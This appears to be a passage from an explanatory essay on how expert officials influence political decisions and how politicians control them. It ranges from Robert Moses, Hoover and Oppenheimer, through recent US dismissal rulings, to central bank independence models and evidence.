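Influence inside a government is hard to measure. An official who dislikes rejection will propose only what the minister is likely to accept, so how often ministers overrule officials is weak evidence of who is in charge. Bach (2021) writes in *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*, a review of research on policy officials, that officials may have considerable freedom to define problems and develop options, but that they anticipate what politicians will want as they do so.

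*How bureaucrats shape political decisions* (Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew, 2021) reports experiments with politicians and officials from five political systems. It argues that information can give officials influence only if they are willing to use it to gain influence, politicians rely on it, and the way it is presented affects what politicians prefer.

Few officials would admit to steering their superiors, so the researchers gave one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one. Officials reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could identify who had agreed with the sensitive one. If the averages were, say, 2.1 and 2.5, the difference would imply that about 40% agreed with the sensitive statement. To study which sources politicians relied on, the researchers gave them an online board with information from various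 sources and recorded what they opened. They found support for all three conditions, and officials were generally willing to use information to influence decisions. The findings show that officials can influence policy this way, but a survey experiment can't show how often they actually change it.

Blom-Hansen and colleagues open with a case from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy at first favoured a limited air strike on the Soviet missiles. The US Air Force told him that only a massive attack would work, so he chose a naval blockade instead. Civilian experts later found that a limited strike would have been realistic. The case illustrates how officials may influence a decision without having power over it. The Air Force's information changed Kennedy's decision, but its commanders did not get the large attack they had argued for.

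In a field experiment in Brazil, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, randomly selected some of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, towns whose mayors had been invited were about 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, were willing to pay for research findings and changed their beliefs in response.

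The letters were cheap, and few mayors object to collecting more tax that people already owe. Information has less effect when it conflicts with what politicians want. In survey experiments, politicians tended to misread evidence that contradicted their existing views, and extra evidence increased the influence of those views. In another experiment, politicians adopted a policy more often after hearing about it from an ideologically sympathetic source, but not after hearing about it from an opposed one. Both results fit Dessein's theory that an expert's knowledge counts for more when the expert and the decision-maker have similar interests.

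Officials' reports also compete with other information for politicians' attention. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* (Senninger and Seeberg, 2024) lists statistics about social problems alongside public concern, news stories and the issues that other parties raise. Officials produce many of the statistics but have little control over the other information.

### Robert Moses and J. Edgar Hoover

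Two American officials kept far more power than these models predict. Robert Moses shaped the roads, bridges and parks of New York from the 1920s to the 1960s without ever winning an election. J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, under eight presidents.

Moses was an expert in government rather than engineering. He had written a doctoral thesis on the British civil service, and politicians in Albany, the state capital, valued his skill at drafting laws. According to Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), Moses wrote the 1924 bill that created a park commission for Long Island. The bill used an obscure definition from an older law to give the commission the power to seize land quickly, and legislators voted for it without noticing that power. Moses knew what the text meant when his nominal masters did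 not, which is the kind of advantage Weber had in mind.

Robert Moses secured his position through the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public body that borrowed money to build a bridge and repaid it from tolls. The authority was originally meant to close once it had paid its debts. Moses drafted amendments, which became law in 1937, that allowed it to issue new bonds before the old ones ran out and spend the money on further projects, so it never had to close. He also wrote its powers into its contracts with bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, so the politicians who had granted these powers could not easily take them back. The tolls gave Moses an income that no mayor or legislature had to approve, and this let him hand out contracts to banks, builders and unions.

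Even before this, Moses had been hard to remove. In 1934 the administration of President Franklin Roosevelt, an old enemy, threatened to withhold federal money for the bridge unless Moses left the authority. Moses told the newspapers about the threat. The public admired his new parks and beaches, and objected so strongly that the administration backed down. Moses, an appointed official, won this open dispute with the president through popularity rather than superior knowledge of bridges.

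Robert Moses's technical experts had no position comparable to his own. When he took over New York's Tunnel Authority in the 1940s, he got rid of its chief engineer, Ole Singstad, one of the world's leading tunnel designers. Singstad's competence did not protect him from Moses, who controlled the money and the board.

Hoover began as an unusually good administrator. As a student he worked at the Library of Congress, and at the Justice Department he built a huge card index of suspected radicals. When he took over the scandal-ridden Bureau of Investigation at 29, he dismissed political appointees, preferred recruits trained in law or accounting, and built up a national fingerprint collection and a crime laboratory. Local police came to depend on these services. He also promoted the bureau through films, radio and the press, so that many Americans came to credit him with beating the gangsters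 of the 1930s.

Hoover's knowledge about crime made him useful to presidents, but the files that politicians feared contained details of prominent people's private lives. He kept some of the most sensitive ones in his own office. Such knowledge made it riskier for a president to overrule him, even if he made no threat. In 1962, for example, the FBI let the White House know that it had discovered President Kennedy's contact with a woman who was also close to a Chicago gangster.

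Historians disagree about how much the files mattered. Beverly Gage argues in the biography *G-Man* (2022) that Hoover stayed in office largely because presidents of both parties found him useful and the public admired him. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement at 70. That decision is easier to explain if Johnson both wanted Hoover's help and feared making an enemy of him.

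Competence seems to have mattered most at the beginning of both careers. It won Moses a governor's confidence and Hoover the directorship, and early successes brought both men public support. They then used their positions to acquire contracts, revenue, secrets and fame, which a rival could not match just by being better at the job. Moses eventually lost his position, but Hoover did not. Their careers are among the best evidence that an official's power can last against the wishes of elected politicians, although the two are famous because so few officials managed it.

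### Why some agencies won autonomy

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, avoids part of this problem by comparing successes with a failure. Carpenter studied the US Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928. He counts an agency as autonomous when it acts as its own officials wish and politicians defer to it despite preferring something else. This is close to power in the sense of getting one's way against others' wishes, and it is a much stricter standard than having a proposal accepted.

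Carpenter argues that an agency must meet all three of these conditions to be autonomous. It must have aims that differ from those of the politicians above it. It must be able to do things that no other body can do as well. And it must have a reputation for this among many groups, so that politicians of either party would suffer politically for opposing it.

Parts of the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture met all three conditions. In the 1890s postal officials began delivering mail to farms as a small trial, and farmers liked it so much that Congress paid to extend it across the country. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at Agriculture, spent years testing food for harmful additives and building alliances with doctors, women's clubs, journalists and some food companies. Their combined pressure helped pass the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which gave his bureau the job of enforcing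 it. The campaign needed Wiley's chemistry, but chemists could not have persuaded Congress without allies.

In some of these victories, politicians may have been following voters rather than deferring to officials. A member of Congress might have funded rural mail because farmers wanted it, for example. Carpenter answers that officials had helped to create that demand by starting the service and organising its supporters. If so, they changed what politicians wanted instead of defeating them, and it is hard to say whose wishes prevailed.

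The Interior Department rarely gained such freedom. Carpenter attributes this partly to high turnover and to a staff of clerks and lawyers with little capacity to develop new programmes. But the department also contained the Reclamation Service, which built dams and canals to irrigate the dry western states and employed some of the best engineers in the country. The engineers completed impressive dams, but costs ran well above the estimates, and farmers who had settled on the irrigated land fell into debt and complained to Congress. The engineers had no group of satisfied users to speak for them. In 1914 Congress gave the farmers more time to pay and took control of the service's spending.

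## How politicians keep control of officials who know more

Congress took over the Reclamation Service's spending even though few of its members could have designed a dam. Most methods of controlling experts let a politician act on something easier to learn than the expert's subject, such as an official's political sympathies, a constituent's complaint or a second opinion.

### Choosing officials and binding them in advance

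A minister who can't judge how high a flood barrier should be may still be able to choose well among engineers. Suppose that, in the earlier barrier example, she could replace the fully informed expert, who wants to build higher than she does by *b*, with a weaker engineer who shares her aims but can tell only whether the right height is in the lower or upper half of the range from 0 to 1. The weaker engineer would build to the middle of that half, with an average squared error of 0.5²/12, or about 0.021. The expert's squared error is b², so the weaker engineer serves the minister better whenever *b* is above about 0.14.

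The minister can make this choice without understanding barriers, but she needs to know what each candidate wants. Party membership and past statements are only a rough guide to that.

Legislators can also set rules for how an agency makes decisions, before they know what those decisions will be. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that this helps because correcting an agency afterwards may take a new law, and the politicians who passed the old one may no longer agree. Suppose the House of Representatives wants to limit a pollutant to 30 units, the Senate to 40 and the president to 50, and they settle on 40. If the agency then sets the limit at 48, the president will veto any bill to lower it, because he prefers 50.

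Procedures make it harder for an agency to surprise politicians with a new policy. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for the final version, and courts can strike the rule down if they don't. Politicians therefore hear of a plan while they can still press the agency to change it. Procedures can also favour one side. A law that makes drug companies prove their products safe protects patients even if the regulator's scientists are friendly to the industry. Legislators need to know who stands to gain or lose from such a law, but they don't need to know which drugs are safe.

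Designing procedures to favour one side doesn't always work. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines how an agency handled public comments on a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. Strict procedures also make an agency more predictable but leave it less freedom to use what it knows, a trade-off Kathleen Bawn analysed in *Political Control Versus Expertise* (1995).

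### Complaints, second opinions and budgets

Once an agency is at work, legislators can find out what it is doing in two ways. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) calls them police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, legislators inspect a sample of the agency's work themselves. With a fire alarm, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine and challenge the agency's decisions, then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that scholars who accused Congress of neglecting oversight had overlooked the second method.

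Suppose 20 of an agency's 1,000 decisions are improper. Inspectors who check 50 decisions at random can expect to find one of them. If each improper decision harms someone who has an even chance of complaining, Congress can expect complaints about ten. Legislators need to know only enough to tell real grievances from false ones, which is easier if groups that raise false alarms lose credibility.

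Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, write that some scholars assume officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, while others assume oversight is enough to prevent it. Complaints are a poor defence against secrecy, because people can't object to what they don't know about. Few Americans could complain about J. Edgar Hoover's files, for example, because they had never seen them.

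A second expert can expose what the first one leaves out. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan analysed a decision-maker who consults two fully informed but biased experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but the second adds nothing useful if both lean the same way. The decision-maker must therefore know which way each expert leans, and real politicians must also be able to follow the argument. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had no second expert to challenge the US Air Force's advice until it was too late.

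Politicians can cut an agency's budget with almost no technical knowledge, although cutting it wisely takes a great deal. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on scientific questions for two decades, by ending its funding. This was easy, but Congress also lost a source of advice that was independent of the executive branch. Robert Moses had protected himself against budget cuts by funding his work with bridge tolls.

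### Dismissal

A politician can dismiss an expert without understanding his work or judging it correctly, as long as she has the right to dismiss him and someone to take over the work. The threat of dismissal alone may be enough to make officials obey, but it can also stop them from telling her things she needs to hear. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections*, a former Food and Drug Administration official warns that easier dismissal makes it riskier for civil servants to object to a dangerous policy on technical grounds.

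Moses's contracts with the Triborough authority's bondholders made him unusually hard to dismiss. According to Robert Caro's biography, Governor Nelson Rockefeller weakened him in 1962. Moses threatened to resign his state posts, as he had often done with earlier governors, and Rockefeller accepted. John Lindsay, who became mayor of New York in 1966, tried to merge the authority into a wider transport body so that its tolls could support the subways. The state legislature did not pass the plan, but Rockefeller then succeeded with a similar one.

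The Chase Manhattan Bank, as the bondholders' trustee, challenged Rockefeller's merger in court. The governor's brother David ran the bank, and the two men settled the case by giving the bondholders slightly higher interest. Moses dropped his opposition because he expected a senior role in the new Metropolitan Transportation Authority. When it absorbed Triborough in March 1968, Moses, aged 79, became a consultant with no power. Rockefeller prevailed by reaching an agreement with the people who could enforce the contracts, which didn't require him to know more about bridges than Moses did. The public had rescued Moses in 1934 but did not do so again. By 1968 he was associated with unpopular slum clearance and a World's Fair that had lost money.

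J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and after the war he chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 they recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Other physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, lobbied for the bomb, and President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

In December 1953 the commission, under a new chairman who distrusted Oppenheimer, suspended his security clearance. The charges concerned his resistance to the hydrogen bomb and his past Communist associations, many of which the commission had known about when it cleared him in 1947. A three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his consultancy was due to end. Weber's officials had an advantage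 because they held the files, but without a clearance Oppenheimer could no longer read the files his advice depended on, however good a physicist he was. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

Several American officials lost their posts in 2025 after their work or advice displeased the administration. On 1 August President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth and lowered its figures for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Trump accused her, without evidence, of rigging the numbers. In June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In August the White House dismissed the CDC's director,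 Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. Monarez testified that Kennedy had told her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists. Kennedy disputed this.

The dismissals had different effects on the experts' work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its next jobs report under McEntarfer's deputy, and the figures were even worse, with only 22,000 new jobs in August and a net loss in June. Hundreds of people collect and process those figures by established methods, whereas vaccine advice depends much more on the judgement of a few committee members. Kennedy's new appointees voted in December 2025 to stop recommending that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine.

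Famous dismissals and famous survivals are equally unrepresentative. Hyman Rickover, the engineer who led the development of America's nuclear submarines, also made enemies among his superiors. In the early 1950s the US Navy twice passed him over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire. Senators who admired his work held up other officers' promotions until the navy promoted him, and he stayed until 1982. Like Moses in 1934, Rickover survived because he had powerful supporters outside his own chain of command.

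### How American law is making dismissal easier

Congress has long passed laws to try to protect some officials from dismissal. The founding statute of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and protects consumers, allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and Congress gave similar protection to the heads of dozens of other agencies. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the only reason he gave was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

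On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts called the old precedent "a result in search of a rationale" (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). He reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, who in turn answers to the voters.

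The decision directly concerned only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court left Federal Reserve governors' protection against at-will removal in place.

In a dissent joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Americans had disagreed about it since the founding. In her view, this unsettled history could not justify ending a practice that dated back to the first modern independent agency in 1887. She also asked why the central bank should be the exception, and what would happen to ordinary civil servants who exercise some executive power.

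Both the dissent and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress could take some of the powers back, but Gorsuch expects presidents would veto the attempt. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still set procedural rules, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts.

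Career civil servants have separate protections. Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, traces them to an 1883 law against political dismissals and a 1912 law that required good cause and advance notice. Candela is a lawyer challenging her own dismissal from the Justice Department.

On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that removed these protections from about 8,000 employees by moving their posts into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 agencies. According to the government's personnel chief, 97% were at or above the highest grade of the general pay scale. Most of the job titles suggested managerial work, but the list also included epidemiologists and physicians at the CDC.

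US federal employees moved to new employment terms can no longer appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears civil servants' cases. If they report wrongdoing, their own agency will investigate instead of an outside office, according to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*. The administration argues that an elected president must be able to direct those who shape policy. Paul Dans, a former senior official at the government's personnel office, told Bloomberg Government that fears of politicisation contradicted the rule, which keeps hiring based on merit.

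The order affected far fewer people than the 50,000 the government first estimated. Bednar suspects that the administration started with senior posts to improve its chances against court challenges from unions and other groups, and that more transfers will follow. By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert, Heckman reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (2026).

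The administration also claims a constitutional right to dismiss some career officials whatever their job category. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board accepted this argument in the case of two immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department. A full federal appeals court agreed to review the decision (Federal News Network, *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing*, 2026). In October District Judge Jesse Furman rejected a similar argument in another case (Wagner, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). In December another court allowed a dismissed immigration judge's challenge to proceed (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

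### What control costs

If politicians choose officials for their loyalty or connections, the work may suffer. Guo Xu measured this in *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), using records of British colonial governors from 1854 to 1966. For most of that time, the minister responsible for the colonies could choose governors at his discretion. Xu identified governors who had social ties to the minister, such as shared ancestry or schooling. Ministers changed often, so Xu could compare the same governor's work when he had ties to the minister and when he did not.

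Governors were more likely to win promotion to better-paid colonies while they were connected to the minister. In those periods they also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. Both the advantage in promotion and the weaker performance disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments around 1930. Because Xu compared the same people at different times, a lack of talent can't explain the weaker performance. Governors seem to have worked less hard when they had a protector.

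*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Such towns should be alike on average except for the result. New parties replaced more municipal staff than re-elected ones, including school staff, and pupils' test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores did not fall in this way at schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control. The comparison doesn't show whether the new staff were less able or whether the upheaval itself harmed pupils.

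Keeping officials who disagree with their leaders also has a drawback. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Career civil servants, unlike political appointees, did not come and go with the president's party, so a procurement officer could end up serving a president from the opposing party. Contracts overseen by officers in that position had cost overruns 8% higher than the average overrun. The economists think these officers were less motivated rather than deliberately sabotaging the government.

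The result gives some support to presidents who want officials with aims similar to their own. It doesn't show that replacing the officers would save money, since newcomers might know less about procurement and the turnover would be disruptive.

### Do politicians who need results have to respect expertise?

Politicians who drive out good officials should eventually suffer for it, which might force them to respect expertise. There is some evidence that they learn, since Britain abolished patronage in the colonies and American politicians chose to protect civil servants in 1883. Fisk, Rosenblum and Shaw (2026) argue in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Scholars*, a court filing for the dismissed immigration judges, that this protection gave presidents more administrative capacity. Research on the 1883 reform is mixed. Aneja and Xu (2024) found in *Strengthening State Capacity* that reformed post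 offices made fewer delivery errors at lower cost, but Moreira and Pérez (2024) found no improvement in the cost-effectiveness of customs collection in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*.

But learning can take a long time if other people suffer the consequences. British ministers kept their patronage for about 75 years of the period Xu studied, and the colonial subjects who lost public investment could not vote them out. Brazilian pupils don't vote either, and few parents would notice a fall of two or three percentile points or know to blame the mayor. The measured losses are real but small enough for a politician to accept in return for control.

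Politicians can also respect expertise without deferring to a particular expert. Truman rejected the advice of Oppenheimer's committee, yet the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952 because other physicists were willing to build it. If nobody else could have done the work, Truman would have had to persuade Oppenheimer or give up the bomb. The studies of patronage and turnover cover jobs that many people could do, so they can't show what politicians would lose by overruling an expert with no substitute.

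Politicians are probably under the most pressure to respect expertise where failure comes quickly and voters can see it. Most people notice when prices rise, and many governments have given central bankers legal protection that few other officials have.

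## Central banks: authority granted by law and limited by politics

A central bank sets interest rates, which determine how expensive it is to borrow money and so affect jobs and prices. Governments used to make these decisions themselves or tell the central bank what to do. Since the 1980s, most have passed laws that give the job to officials they can't easily dismiss. The standard explanation of why governments gave up this power has little to do with how much central bankers know, although central bankers look like a good case for the claim that competence brings authority, since they are highly trained and their decisions can cause a government to lose an election.

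### Why governments tie their own hands

In 1983 the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon modelled a government that dislikes inflation but also wants more output, and so more jobs, than the economy can sustain. It tries to minimise a loss:

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

Here π is inflation, y is the percentage by which output is above or below its normal level, and k is how far above normal the government would like it to be. The weight λ (lambda) measures how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. Output depends on whether inflation surprises people:

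y = π − πᵉ + ε

Expected inflation is πᵉ, and ε is a shock, such as a slump in exports, that averages zero over time. Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people.

Suppose λ = 1 and k = 2, and the government promises zero inflation. If everyone believed the promise and no shock occurred, the government would do best to break its promise and allow 1% inflation, which would raise output by 1%. But if people expected 1%, the government would choose 1.5%, and if they expected 1.5%, it would choose a still higher rate. The increases stop only at 2%, where the government no longer gains from surprising people with higher inflation.

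In general, the government loses π and gains λ(k − y) from a little more inflation, so it lets inflation rise until the two are equal. People don't keep making the same mistake, so output averages its normal level, y = 0. Average inflation is therefore λk, or 2% in the example, and the government gets no extra output from it.

As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a "conservative" central banker, who cares less about output than the government does, and let that person set monetary policy. If λ, the weight on output, is 0.25 for the banker and 1 for the government, average inflation falls from 2% to 0.5%. But the banker also does less to cushion shocks. In the model, output absorbs a share 1/(1 + λ) of each shock, which rises from 50% to 80%. An export slump that would lower output by 2% if nobody reacted lowers it by 1% under the government and 1.6% under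 the banker.

The table compares three bankers, using the government's own preferences to calculate its loss and assuming that shocks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points:

| Banker's weight on output (λ) | Average inflation | Share of a shock that output absorbs | Government's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the government) | 2% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 80% | 3.5 |
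| 0 | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |

A banker who ignored output altogether would eliminate average inflation but leave recessions so severe that the government would prefer the moderate one.

This banker knows nothing that the government doesn't, since both see the shock and could work out the right interest rate. The government gains by delegating because the banker has different aims and the authority to act on them. In the earlier example of the flood barrier, by contrast, the minister wanted an expert whose aims were close to her own.

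### The power to overrule

Rogoff's remedy works only if the government can't simply take the decision back. Most governments can, but doing so has consequences, such as a public quarrel or a fall in the currency. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) adds a penalty for overriding the central bank to the model.

With λ = 1, inflation *d* points away from the government's preferred rate increases the government's loss by d². If overruling the banker adds a loss of 1, the government will tolerate any rate within one point of the one it wants. Suppose people expect 0.5% inflation and, in a normal year, the government would choose 1.25% and the banker 0.5%. The difference is less than a point, so the government lets the banker set inflation at 0.5%.

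Then a shock threatens to cut output by 3%. The government would now choose inflation of 2.75% and the banker 1.1%. To avoid being overruled, the banker allows 1.75%, which is exactly one point below what the government wants. (People who foresaw such concessions would expect slightly more than 0.5% from the start, which the example ignores.)

In Lohmann's model, the government never overrules the banker, because the banker always gives way just enough. Years without a dismissal or an open quarrel are therefore weak evidence that a central bank has power. Lohmann also found that the government does best when overriding the banker is difficult but possible, because the banker can then act freely in ordinary times but has to help in an emergency.

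In 1961 the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, resigned after a bitter public dispute with the government. Since 1967 the law has allowed the finance minister to give the bank a written directive on monetary policy, but the minister has to publish it. No minister has ever issued one.

### Laws and the support behind them

Economists distinguish a central bank's legal independence, the autonomy its statute grants, from its actual independence, the autonomy it has in practice. Legal independence is easier to measure. Romelli's *Trends in central bank independence* (2024) scores the laws of 155 countries from 0 to 1 on 42 questions, such as who appoints the governor and how much the bank may lend to the government. Between 1923 and 2023, governments increased independence 279 times and reduced it 91 times. Reforms slowed between 2010 and 2015, but governments have since increased independence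 35 times and reduced it seven times.

*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) covers 192 countries since 1970. Of the 174 reforms since 2000, 42 (24%) reduced independence, and the average independence score has stayed at about 0.6 since 2010. Older datasets tended to leave out authoritarian countries and others whose laws were hard to find. Central banks in these countries are less independent, so researchers may have overestimated how widely central bank independence had spread.

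Garriga also found that reforms since 2000 have generally tightened the limits on lending to governments and strengthened the focus on stable prices but have not given governors more protection. Politicians seem to have been more willing to restrict what the bank does for them than to give up power over its governor.

A central bank's score for legal independence doesn't determine its country's inflation. Garriga does not count the central banks of Japan or Australia as legally independent, although both countries have had low inflation for most of the past three decades. The political economist Adam Posen argued in 1993 that laws granting independence reflect the political influence of banks and other lenders, who lose money when inflation erodes what borrowers owe them. Where lenders have that influence, they press for both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the two occur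 together even if the law has little effect of its own.

In *Rational Fictions* (2002), Kathleen McNamara gave a different reason to doubt the laws' effect. She argued that governments copied independent central banks from one another because the arrangement had come to look modern and legitimate, without good evidence that they needed it.

The pattern of reforms partly supports both sceptics. Romelli (2022), in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design*, found that countries were more likely to increase central bank independence if they were behind their neighbours or had taken a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which fits governments imitating others or seeking approval. But reforms also followed periods of high inflation, so some governments were probably responding to a real problem. Nationalist governments tended to reduce independence.

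Two disputes in Germany show how much a central bank's influence can depend on public support. In 1990 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank and among the most respected in the world, advised against exchanging East German wages and savings for West German marks at one to one. Chancellor Helmut Kohl used that rate anyway for wages, and for savings up to a limit, because East Germans wanted it and he was pushing for rapid reunification. In 1997 the finance minister, Theo Waigel, planned to revalue the Bundesbank's gold and use the paper profit to meet the conditions for joining the euro. The Bundesbank objected publicly, newspapers and voters took its side, and Waigel retreated. The bank had the same legal independence and much the same expertise in both disputes.

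Rogoff wrote in a 2019 article, quoted in The Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*, that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking".

### How often central banks give way

In *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), the economist Carola Binder studied actual independence by searching analysts' reports on 118 central banks for signs of political pressure. She found such signs for about 10% of the banks in an average year between 2010 and 2018. Over 90% of the pressure was for looser policy, usually lower interest rates, which fits Barro and Gordon's assumption that governments are tempted to inflate.

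Binder recorded whether each bank was resisting pressure or giving way, but "resisting" included banks that had not yet been tested, where analysts merely thought that pressure was possible (Binder's presentation of the data, 2019). For example, Binder counted Angola's central bank as resisting because of a report that it might come under pressure if growth slowed.

In Binder's *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), the seven central banks that most often faced political pressure were those of Angola, Turkey, Argentina, Myanmar, Venezuela, Syria and Japan. All but Syria's and Japan's were also among the seven that most often gave way, along with Vietnam's and the bank that six central African countries share. Banks that were pressured often thus tended to give way often, perhaps because politicians keep applying pressure when it works.

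Legal independence was almost unrelated to how often a bank faced pressure. Turkey's central bank scored about 0.9 for legal independence, around the 90th percentile, yet it faced pressure in 60% of the quarters Binder studied. In a summary for the blog Econbrowser, Binder adds that in poorer countries, legal independence was associated with slightly less pressure. Inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure, even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that people may expect the bank to give way eventually and raise their prices in advance.

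Argentina shows how pressure can lead to a change in the law. In January 2010 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner wanted to use the central bank's reserves to pay government debts, but the bank's governor, Martín Redrado, refused. She tried to dismiss him by decree, a judge reinstated him, and he resigned a few weeks later. His successor was more compliant, and in 2012 Congress changed the bank's charter so that the government could borrow more of the reserves.

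In *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, Gavin and Manger (2023) asked whether populists, who present themselves as defending ordinary people against a corrupt elite, do better in disputes with their central banks. They modelled these disputes the way political scientists model threats between countries. A public fight may hurt the government by frightening investors, but a government willing to take that risk can often win concessions without changing the law.

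Gavin and Manger used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analysts' reports. Populist governments were more likely than others to attack their central banks in public, and interest rates tended to fall afterwards. Attacks by other governments had no such effect. According to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*, the most populist governments could get rates lowered by about 0.3 percentage points, a modest concession roughly the size of one ordinary rate cut. Pressure from financial markets could deter politicians from interfering.

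If central bankers give way under threat, governments shouldn't need to dismiss them often. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan found something close to this in *Does Populism Erode Central Bank Independence?* (2026), which covers about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. As populist rhetoric grew within a country, legal independence fell by 4.6 or 11.7 percentage points, depending on the index. But populist governments were no more likely than others to remove a governor before the end of a term. The economists suggest that pressure may already achieve what a dismissal would, as it does with Lohmann's banker. The data can't rule out another explanation, that populists want to dismiss governors but fear how investors would react.

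### Replacing the governor

A government can also wait for a governor's term to end and appoint someone friendlier. Baerg, Gray and Willisch (2020) point out in *Opportunistic, not Optimal Delegation* that even some highly independent central banks have leaders with political experience.

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied all 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They read news reports from the time to decide whether politics had motivated each change. A change counted as political if, for example, the government had attacked the outgoing governor's policies or chosen an ally as the successor. Routine successions and resignations over personal scandals did not count as political.

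By this standard, 50 of the changes were political, or 38%. The share was 48% in emerging economies and 13% in rich ones, and a country's legal independence score did not predict it. Governors who left in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. Their successors also had different backgrounds:

| New governors | After a political change | After a routine change |
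|---|---|---|
| Had mainly worked in central banking | 32% | 56% |
| Had a doctorate | 34% | 60% |
| Belonged to a political party when they took office | 30% | 5% |

The economists followed each country for two years after the announcement and compared it with countries that had not recently changed governor. They allowed for earlier trends in inflation, growth and interest rates, since a government might replace its governor because the economy was already in trouble. When governors were replaced for political reasons, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. Routine replacements had no comparable effect on interest rates. The estimates are imprecise, but their direction matches what politicians usually want from a central bank.

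Professional forecasters also expected political appointees to resist inflation less. For each additional percentage point of inflation they predicted, they expected the interest rate to be 0.73 points higher under a routinely appointed governor, but only about 0.49 points higher under a political appointee.

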